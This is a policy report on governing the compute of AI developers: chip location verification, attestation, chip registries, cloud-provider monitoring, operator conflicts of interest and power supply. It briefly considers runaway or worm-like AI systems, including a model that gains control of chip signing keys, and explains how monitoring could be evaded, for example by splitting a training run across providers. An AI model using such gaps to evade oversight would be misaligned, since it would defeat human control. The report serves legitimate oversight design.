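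### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Export authorities also want to know where a chip goes after its sale. Location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must travel both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

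Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best in practice. This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building or the company using the chip.

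Nvidia had built such a feature by December 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional software update. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make its tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server data with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has given no start date, and has said that the tool only reads data and cannot disable a chip.

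The Chip Security Act would make this voluntary effort a legal duty. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia is now deploying a tracking tool, so feasibility is probably no longer the main obstacle.

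The bill was not law as of early December. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders might release the text within days.

The Chip Security Act would do little about chips that a developer keeps in the United States. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, and could choose among options such as on-site audits and timed signals. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip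 Security Act* (2025), would also have let a company with US headquarters certify that all of its own chips were accounted for, if the department found that it kept them under continuous and secure control. A developer that met these conditions could have certified its own chips abroad in this way.

### What export controls are for

Officials use export controls to decide who gets chips and where. The January 2025 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions models that could help design weapons of mass destruction, but BIS treats that risk as a reason to keep chips from China and other countries of concern. It has not required any developer to show that its models are safe. None of the 21 questions on the vetting form covers a model's abilities or its developer's controls, so an American developer with a dangerous system would pass if its corporate record were clean.

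BIS comes closest to addressing safety in its criteria for approved designers, which include an applicant's ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources". It can also suspend or revoke a company's approval. A future administration might try to interpret "misuse" as covering an AI system that its developer can't control, but this would go beyond the purpose of a rule about smuggling, and revocation would have little effect on chips going to US data centers.

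A developer that designs its own chips therefore avoids a seller's questions about smuggling, but no check on whether its models are safe.

### Metering, licensing and attestation

Researchers have proposed building checks, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, into the chip itself so that they keep working after delivery. With metering, a chip keeps a protected count of the calculations it has done, and an outsider who reads the counts from many chips can estimate the size of a training run. With licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital permit, which some authority has to renew. Of these proposals, only licensing would let an outsider stop a chip that is already installed. The main objection to this power is that an error or a break-in at the licensing authority could shut down computing at hospitals and banks along with the dangerous system.

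Both depend on attestation, which lets an outsider check a chip's identity or the software it runs by verifying a cryptographic statement the chip produces. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already support it as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data while a chip processes it. Reuters' sources said the location tool would use the same features.

Attestation starts in the factory, where the chip receives a secret key that should never leave it. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key, which anyone may know, belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.

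Later, an outside verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, r. The chip computes a fingerprint, h, of the software it has loaded. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs r and h together with its secret key and sends back the result:

signature = Sign(secret key, r and h)

The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed r and h. Because r is new each time, the chip cannot have produced the answer in advance. The verifier also checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares h with a list of fingerprints of approved software.

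A successful check means a particular chip has loaded particular software. If the fingerprint covers the model file, the verifier can also learn which model is running, which would help enforce a ban on a specific model. The check does not show whether the model is behaving safely, since the same software can run both safe and unsafe sessions.

### Who vouches for a developer's own chip

A valid signature shows only that whoever signed the statement held the secret key. The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer's certificate that the key is inside a real chip, and the chip designer's assurance that the circuits measure the software correctly. When OpenAI runs a model on an Nvidia GPU, both assurances come from Nvidia, which has no obvious reason to misstate what OpenAI is doing. If OpenAI holds the signing keys for Jalapeño, both come from OpenAI, and an outsider who doubts what OpenAI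 says about its data centers gains little from a signed statement that also depends on trusting OpenAI. Google has presumably been in this position with its TPUs for years.

A developer can still use self-attestation by its own chips to find every machine running a stolen or runaway model, provided the model hasn't gained control of the signing keys. Signed statements also leave evidence, so if an inspector later shows that one is false, the developer will find it hard to blame a clerical error.

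If outsiders do not trust a developer, the most direct remedy is for someone else to hold the signing keys. A foundry, a packaging company or a public body could load the chips' secret keys and sign the certificates, so the developer could not certify a chip alone. TSMC and Samsung are natural candidates because they already handle every chip, but they would be certifying their own paying customers' hardware. This would solve the identity problem, but the verifier would still depend on the developer's circuits.

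Outsiders could check the circuits if the developer published the design or let them inspect it. The part of the chip that stores the key and measures the software is small, and a developer could publish its design without revealing how the accelerator performs calculations. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed an open design of this kind, called Caliptra, for data-center chips. Someone would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. An independent laboratory could take apart randomly chosen chips, much as TechInsights took apart Huawei's accelerator, and the foundry could compare the published design with the layout it received.

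Regulators could also monitor network traffic instead of relying on the chip. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so another company's equipment, installed on the cables between racks, could estimate what kind of work is under way. Broadcom's switches already carry this traffic in Jalapeño racks, but they belong to whoever runs the data center, and independent measurement would need equipment that the operator cannot alter. It would also be less precise than attestation, especially for inference, which may involve only a few chips at a time.

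These arrangements are unlikely to appear without a mandate, because developers gain little commercially from letting outsiders check their chips. A law that covered only chips offered for sale would miss the custom ones. Legislators could define the covered chips by performance, as BIS does for exports, and make the duty apply when the chips are manufactured or installed. The burden would fall on companies with valuable secrets in their designs, and each added inspector could leak them. But AI companies already show their designs to Broadcom, TSMC and Samsung under confidentiality agreements, which weakens the secrecy objection.

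### Registering chips without a sale

A chip registry would keep an up-to-date record of each advanced accelerator's owner and location. For chips on the open market, regulators could build most of it from sales records. Developers don't sell the chips they design for themselves, so the registry would need figures from further up the supply chain. TSMC knows how many processors it made, the memory maker knows how many memory stacks it delivered, and the packaging line's records show how many finished units it shipped. If a developer declared 80,000 installed chips and the packaging line had shipped 100,000, an inspector could ask about the other 20,000. Some would be spares or defective, but the developer would have to account for them.

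Foundries' quarterly reports to BIS already contain some of the information a registry would need, since they list the designer, product and quantity. But approved designers such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are exempt, and the reports cover exports and transfers abroad, which probably leaves out many chips that go straight to US data centers. To count developers' own chips, BIS or Congress would have to end the exemption and include shipments into the United States.

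## What data center operators can see, and what changes when the developer is the operator

A registry would show how many chips a developer has. The company that runs the data center can also see how heavily those chips are used, and it can turn them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, similar to banks that watch for money laundering and airlines that check passengers' identities.

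The proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log who used which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to its owner. As verifiers, they check a customer's statements against what the machines did. As enforcers, they restrict or end a customer's access. These duties would apply only to customers large enough to train or run the most capable models.

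Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any very large training run, and a developer tells its compute provider that it is training several small models instead. The provider checks this claim against its own records and reports a mismatch. This check has some value because the developer does not keep the records.

### What an operator can infer

Providers already collect much of the relevant data for billing and maintenance, as Heim and colleagues learned from privacy policies and from interviews with six commercial providers.

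| Data | What the provider can infer | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, by giving false details |
| Chips rented and hours of use | An upper limit on the compute used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw | How hard the chips work, and possibly whether they are training or running a model | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
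| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job, and what kind of job it is | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data, prompts and answers | What the model is and what it is doing | Providers normally cannot look |

In 2024 a large training run could be recognized by its tens of thousands of accelerators, which worked at a fairly constant rate and exchanged data with each other in regular patterns but had little contact with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize jobs from such patterns, and in one test it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would do as well in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware.

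Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training runs that customers should have reported, software that misjudges 5 percent of jobs will catch 9 or 10 of those runs but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A provider would therefore need to collect declarations from customers and ask follow-up questions before accusing anyone.

The patterns also change with training methods. Much of training now involves inference, so a provider relying on the 2024 pattern could mistake part of a training run for ordinary use.

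Unsafe autonomous operation is even harder to recognize. Power draw and internal traffic would look about the same whether an AI agent was repairing its user's software or breaking into someone else's. A provider might notice suspicious connections to outside networks, but it would usually need the customer's data to learn what the agent was doing.

### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues call the estimation of a customer's compute "compute accounting". The basic formula is:

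operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is a chip's actual computing rate as a share of its peak rate. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data.

The paper applies this to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. It says that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. Nvidia's published peak rate for the main version of the H100 is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so:

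60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

The result is about 60 percent above the threshold. At the published rate, 38,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 60,000 chips would do so in 57. The paper gives no peak rate, but its figures are consistent with a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. That is lower than Nvidia's figure even for the slower version of the H100 (756 trillion), perhaps because the calculation allowed for downtime or other losses. A regulator that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000 that could also cross the threshold.

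The peak rate also depends on which number format the customer used, and a bill does not show this. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same cluster could perform up to 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time.

An estimate from billing data is an upper limit on what a customer could have done, because the chips may have stood idle or run ten small jobs instead of one large one. For a closer estimate, the provider can read counters built into the chips or measure the traffic to and from their memory.

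Customers could also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a cluster fast enough for a reportable run deserves attention even if the customer stops early. They also argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Using that many would still be difficult, but large developers now buy from several providers for ordinary commercial reasons, so a divided workload no longer looks suspicious, and someone would have to add up the providers' figures to detect a run above the threshold.

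### Cutting off a customer

A provider can close a customer's account at any time because it controls the machines and the software that grants access to them. It can much less easily stop one particular model. Heim and colleagues say an enforcer might disable an uncontrollable, worm-like AI system, but they judge that providers could not yet act against individual models without seeing customers' code or data. A provider that received a warning might therefore have to suspend the whole account. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, this would shut down the safe services along with the dangerous one, so the provider would probably hesitate.

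Microsoft's treatment of an Israeli military customer in 2025 shows how a cut-off can happen. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a new review after that report and protests by some of its employees. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

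The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and Smith said they had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft therefore already had enough information to act, but did not put it together until journalists said what to look for, and then took seven weeks to act. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first article.

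No law required Microsoft to do this. It enforced its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, against a customer that was small relative to its business. A provider whose largest customer is an AI developer would have much more to lose by enforcing its terms against that developer.

### Who runs the machines

Google and Meta run their AI mainly in data centers they operate themselves, although Meta also rents capacity from companies such as CoreWeave. A developer can control a data center without owning the building. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, would own 80 percent of the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, while Meta would manage construction and lease the site. As landlords, the funds do not see what the machines compute.

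OpenAI relies more on outside operators. At its first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center and Oracle supplies the computing service. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more US sites. OpenAI also rents computing capacity from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon built a cluster for it in Indiana, Project Rainier, with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers of its own design in Texas and New York. The cloud company Fluidstack would build them, and the first would open in 2026.

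Several of these operators own part of the developer they host. The stakes below are those the companies or the press had reported by the end of 2025.

| Developer | Operator | Operator's interest in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Same company |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Same company |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27 percent |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Partner in Stargate |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Minority stake, after investing $8 billion |
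| Anthropic | Google | About 14 percent (reported) |

OpenAI and Anthropic still have outside operators who could report them or cut them off, but most of these operators have an interest in the two companies' success.

### When the operator and the developer share an interest

Heim and colleagues write that linked providers and developers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They cite Google, which builds data centers for its own products, and the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon.

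An independent provider that falsifies its records takes a legal risk to protect someone else's product. A provider that owns part of the developer is also protecting its own investment. If disclosure of a safety violation cut the developer's value by $100 billion, a shareholder with 27 percent would lose $27 billion on paper, in addition to any lost rent. If the provider and the developer are one company, falsifying records doesn't require collusion between firms. The same management decides who keeps the records and what the regulator receives, and no outside firm has invoices that the regulator could check them against.

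A data center operator that owns part of a developer may still have reasons to report its violations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers they host, so they have some reason to report a violation, or even to exaggerate it. A large shareholder would also lose heavily if the developer's system caused a disaster.

A developer that runs its own data center can read the code, prompts and answers that an outside provider normally cannot, so it can find and stop one misbehaving model without shutting down everything else. But the public loses a separate operator that could step in if the developer did not want to act.

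Under the paper's proposal, a large technology company that runs models for itself could not avoid the rules by calling its usage "internal provisions" or by failing to name itself as a customer. Google's data center division, for example, would have to keep the same records on Google's AI researchers as on an outside renter. An internal division can keep these records quite well, but it is less able than an outside operator to verify the researchers' statements or cut off their access, because both groups answer to the same chief executive.

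Heim and colleagues therefore want extra outside scrutiny and reporting wherever provider and developer are linked. Their most immediate proposal is a whistleblower scheme. Engineers who run a cluster would know if the company had reported only half the cluster's true size, and protecting them would not require the company to change its structure. But the scheme works only if someone notices the violation and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

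The paper also suggests that regulators may have to directly inspect the data centers of companies that supply their own compute. An inspector could compare the developer's declared training runs with its chip count, power use and network logs. The paper mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative. These cryptographic methods could let a company prove a statement about its compute use without revealing the data behind it, but adapting them to this purpose needs more research.

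For the longer term, the paper suggests something like banking supervision. Governments could license compute providers and make the license, or access to the newest chips, depend on compliance. They could also require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, and use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that most encourage collusion. Rules in other industries already restrict how the owner of a platform may do business on it.

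Licensing would be harder to enforce against the largest companies. Revoking Google's license would also cut off every other user of Google's cloud, so the threat might not be credible. Licensing each data center separately, or only the largest AI clusters, would make enforcement easier.

Requiring data center operators to be independent of developers comes closest to restoring the oversight lost when a developer runs its own data centers, but it is also the most disruptive remedy. The paper does not say how much independence would be enough, or whether a separate division with its own managers would qualify. It lists in-house compute among its unsolved challenges. Its proposal therefore fits a developer that rents from an independent cloud company much better than it fits Google or Meta.

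A later proposal, *From Compute to Coercion*, would impose heavier duties on infrastructure providers that have more control over the infrastructure and more leverage over the customer, among other factors. A developer that runs its own data centers has the maximum control and leverage, so it would presumably have the heaviest duties.

### What became of the legal basis

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the United States had begun to build such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of safety tests. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, including clusters they owned for their own use. But that threshold was too high to cover some clusters that could finish a reportable training run in two months. For example, 60,000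 H100 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, reach only 6 × 10¹⁹. The order also gave no method for checking what developers reported.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*), ending the reporting duties for domestic developers and clusters.

The order had also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The department proposed a know-your-customer rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

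An industry group, i2Coalition (2024), objected that providers can't identify foreign customers without collecting information from every customer, including Americans. In March 2025, the AI policy database AGORA listed the proposal as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department does not seem to have completed it since. Part of the proposal's legal basis, an order about foreign hackers that Trump signed in January 2021, still stands.

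Neither version would have made cloud companies check American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted the duty to cover those developers too. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The nearest successor is an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a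 chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.

A data center operator must therefore know who its large customers are and who owns them, but it does not have to find out whether their models are safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export restrictions.

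Congress has been considering broader powers. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license when someone only uses a chip remotely, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The November rule instead attached the license to the hardware, so it appears to leave out chips that never leave the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them. A draft House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would address that case by making providers verify foreign customers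 who use US data centers.

All of these measures concern foreign customers, so none would check an American developer's models, whether it rented the machines or owned them.

### The constitutional objection

Lu argues that a stricter monitoring law could violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company may search its own systems, but if it does so mainly because the government requires it to, courts may treat it as the government's agent. The large cloud companies do not appear to examine the content of customers' training runs voluntarily, so a law requiring them to would probably make them government agents.

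Whether the search would be unreasonable depends on what the provider hands over. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials. Lu thinks the government could likewise obtain records of chips rented and hours used. Encrypted training data would probably keep its protection, because the customer deliberately hid it. But the law here is unsettled, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone cannot create a protected expectation of privacy.

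Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the size of a training run. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help criminals is on weaker legal ground, because it calls for an opinion. Lu thinks the duty most vulnerable to challenge is one that makes providers write software to break their own encryption, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

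The basic checks that Heim and colleagues propose largely avoid these problems. A provider can estimate the type and size of a job from its bills, power meters and network equipment without reading the customer's data. For more detailed questions, they suggest confidential computing, in which a model runs in a sealed part of the hardware that even the data center's operator can't read. The customer could then use attestation to prove one fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, and keep everything else secret. Lu also recommends privacy-preserving methods like these, but warns that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

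Confidential computing has another drawback for safety. The sealing that protects an honest customer's secrets also prevents the provider from inspecting a hosted system that it suspects is doing harm. The provider could still cut the system off, but would have to base that decision on evidence from outside the system.

Lu's argument is weaker when a developer runs its own data centers. The argument depends largely on customers' secrets and cloud companies' promises to protect them, and a developer training its own model has no separate customer. The developer still has constitutional rights, and its users' conversations would still deserve protection. But a law requiring it to report the size and timing of its own training runs would probably survive a legal challenge, for the same reasons that Lu thinks cloud companies could be made to report usage.

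## How developers secure electricity

The operator of a data center can switch off its machines, and so can its electricity supplier. That supplier has usually been a utility with little interest in what its customers compute. AI developers and their partners now also contract with particular power plants, put gas generators beside their data centers and, in Alphabet's case, buy a power company. They do this mainly to get power sooner. A grid connection can take as long as a decade, and developers will pay extra to avoid the wait, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

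Most of these arrangements give developers less control over their electricity supply than the announcements suggest. A developer can contract for a nuclear plant's entire output and still depend on the local grid for all its power.

### Supply under a utility tariff

Most developers buy electricity from the local utility under a tariff, a schedule of prices and conditions approved by a state regulator. The utility owns power plants or buys power from companies that do. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana works this way. Entergy, the local utility, first planned three gas plants for it with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, and state regulators approved them in August 2025. The plan has since grown to ten plants, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports AI data center boom* (2026). The plants are meant to serve Meta, but Entergy will own and run them. Entergy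 depends on gas pipelines to supply them, and the regional grid operator coordinates them with other plants in the region.

Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes special tariffs that many states have added for very large users. These often make the customer pay a deposit or a minimum bill even if it never uses the power. After Ohio Power introduced such a tariff, the demand waiting for supply fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). This drop, once applicants had to commit money, is a good reason to distrust announced figures in general.

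### Power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a particular plant's output at an agreed price. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, October 2026) describes a 20-year agreement between Google and Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States. Constellation will upgrade equipment at 11 reactors to add 890 megawatts. Canary Media values the deal at $4.3 billion (*Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*). Constellation will keep running the reactors, which supply the PJM grid, covering parts of 13 states from Illinois to Washington, D.C.

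Google's data centers will not receive that power in any physical sense. Output from every plant on a shared grid mixes, and nobody can direct one reactor's electricity to one building. Many purchase agreements don't even try to match a plant with a building and only settle a difference in price:

payment to the plant = (agreed price − market price) × output

Suppose the agreed price is $80 per megawatt-hour. The plant sells its electricity on the open market. If the market price is $60, the developer pays the plant $20, and if the market price is $100, the plant pays the developer $20, so the plant ends up with $80 either way. The developer separately pays its own utility for the electricity its data center uses.

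Developers often count such purchases against the electricity they use in a year. Google is backing a 2.5-gigawatt solar project in Arkansas that should start feeding the regional grid in 2029 (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*). If the panels average a quarter of their full output, they will produce as much electricity in a year as a data center would use if it drew a steady 625 megawatts. Google could then say it had matched all of that data center's consumption, although at night the data center would run mostly on power from other plants.

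The plant's operator therefore has very little power over the data center. If Constellation broke its contract, Google would lose a fixed price and a claim to carbon-free energy, but its machines would keep running. If the local utility disconnected a Google data center, the contract would not help Google.

### Contracts that restart or finance a plant

A developer has more influence when a plant would not run without its contract. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. The reactor had not restarted by late September 2026. Constellation expected to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027, with help from a $1 billion federal loan, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes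 environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

Like any other plant, Crane needs the grid. Federal regulators had to approve a transfer of 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The reactor's reopening depended largely on Microsoft's money, but Constellation will operate it under a federal license, and Microsoft's data centers will still draw power from the PJM grid.

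In October 2025, Google signed a similar contract with NextEra, lasting 25 years. NextEra plans to restart the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa in early 2029. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* lists three American restarts totaling 2.25 gigawatts and names Microsoft and Google as backers.

Electricity from new reactor designs is further off. Google agreed in 2024 to buy up to 500 megawatts from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build and run by 2035. Amazon invested in X-energy the same year. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, would run X-energy's first reactors for Amazon in Washington State in the 2030s.

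Meta announced the largest nuclear package, of up to 6.6 gigawatts, in January 2026. About 2.2 gigawatts of it comes from two Ohio plants that Vistra already runs, so that part adds no new supply. Upgrades account for another 0.4 gigawatts. The remaining 4 gigawatts or so would come from reactors that TerraPower and Oklo have yet to build.

Fusion is the least certain source. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy at least 50 megawatts from Helion's first fusion plant, starting in 2028, although no fusion plant has yet supplied customers with electricity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested heavily in Helion and chaired Oklo's board until April 2025. His shares are a personal investment and do not entitle OpenAI to any power, although people sometimes cite his ties to the two companies as evidence that OpenAI is integrating into energy. When Altman left Oklo's board, the company said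 the change would make it easier to do business with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI.

### Generation beside the data center

Behind-the-meter power comes from a plant on or beside the user's site and does not pass through the public grid's meter. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has both a grid connection and behind-the-meter gas turbines, which Crusoe built along with the data center. Crusoe finished 360 megawatts of turbines in January 2026, after 13 months of construction, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The campus should eventually have a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts.

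Oracle, which runs the computing service at Abilene, presents the turbines as a supplement. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) wrote that the site draws mainly on the Texas grid and that the gas plant will ultimately provide backup in place of diesel generators. In spring 2026, however, the turbines seem to have been part of the regular supply. Epoch AI, a research group, put the campus at 0.6 gigawatts and described its power as a mix of on-site gas and grid electricity. A thermal image published by Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, shows one of ten turbines running in late March. (One turbine might have been on test, so the image proves little by itself.)

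Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines totaling nearly a gigawatt from GE Vernova but has not said where it will install them. Cleanview infers from the total that most are for Abilene.

OpenAI and Oracle planned to run OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, 40 minutes away, entirely off the public grid, on gas generators that VoltaGrid builds and manages, according to ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, called the 2.3-gigawatt order the largest ever for on-site gas. By November 2026, the plan had grown to 620 engines and 2.582 gigawatts, the amount in a permit described in Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026).

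If the campus stays off the grid, no utility will be able to disconnect it, but OpenAI will still rely on an outside supplier, VoltaGrid, which could physically stop the engines. VoltaGrid is probably less independent of OpenAI than a utility would be, because these engines serve a single campus.

Anthropic has moved from buying power toward owning generators. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators, or $2,000 per kilowatt, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). A Texas company, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators but lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but took over its orders instead. The deal did not include OnePWR's staff, so Anthropic will have to hire operators or pay a contractor. Nobody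 outside the deal seems to know where the generators will go.

Outsiders often struggle to learn which company a power plant will serve. Cleanview linked a planned 7.5-gigawatt gas plant in Texas to Amazon by comparing permits with satellite images, and then confirmed this with Amazon, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).

### Ownership of a power company

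Alphabet has gone furthest, by buying Intersect, which develops power plants and data centers on shared sites. It announced the purchase in December 2025, for $4.75 billion in cash plus the company's debt (Alphabet, 2025), and completed it on March 10, 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power*, 2026). Other investors kept the plants that Intersect was already running in Texas and its whole California business, so Alphabet bought a team and several gigawatts of unfinished projects, but few if any working power plants.

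Intersect keeps its own brand and its founder, Sheldon Kimber, still runs it, but Kimber now answers to the customer.

In June 2026 Intersect (2026) said its Quantum project in Haskell County, Texas, would start operating that month with 640 megawatts of solar panels and 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Google had only recently begun to build the data center beside it. A second project, Meitner, will combine more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries with some on-site gas. Google says this dedicated power will "help meet" the data center's demand, which implies that the grid will supply the rest. The company has not disclosed the site's peak demand or opening date, according to POWER Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*. The public therefore can't tell how much power the grid will supply.

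Google also keeps buying electricity from other companies. Between January and May 2026, four energy developers announced purchase agreements with Google for about 3.1 gigawatts, several times Quantum's capacity.

### Announced and operating capacity

By October 2026, data center developers in the United States had announced more than 115 gigawatts of behind-the-meter gas plants. Newsroom America reports that Cleanview counted 15.8 gigawatts under construction and 4.9 in operation. BloombergNEF's count of American proposals is higher, at 165 gigawatts, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) notes that this total is not a forecast of what companies will build.

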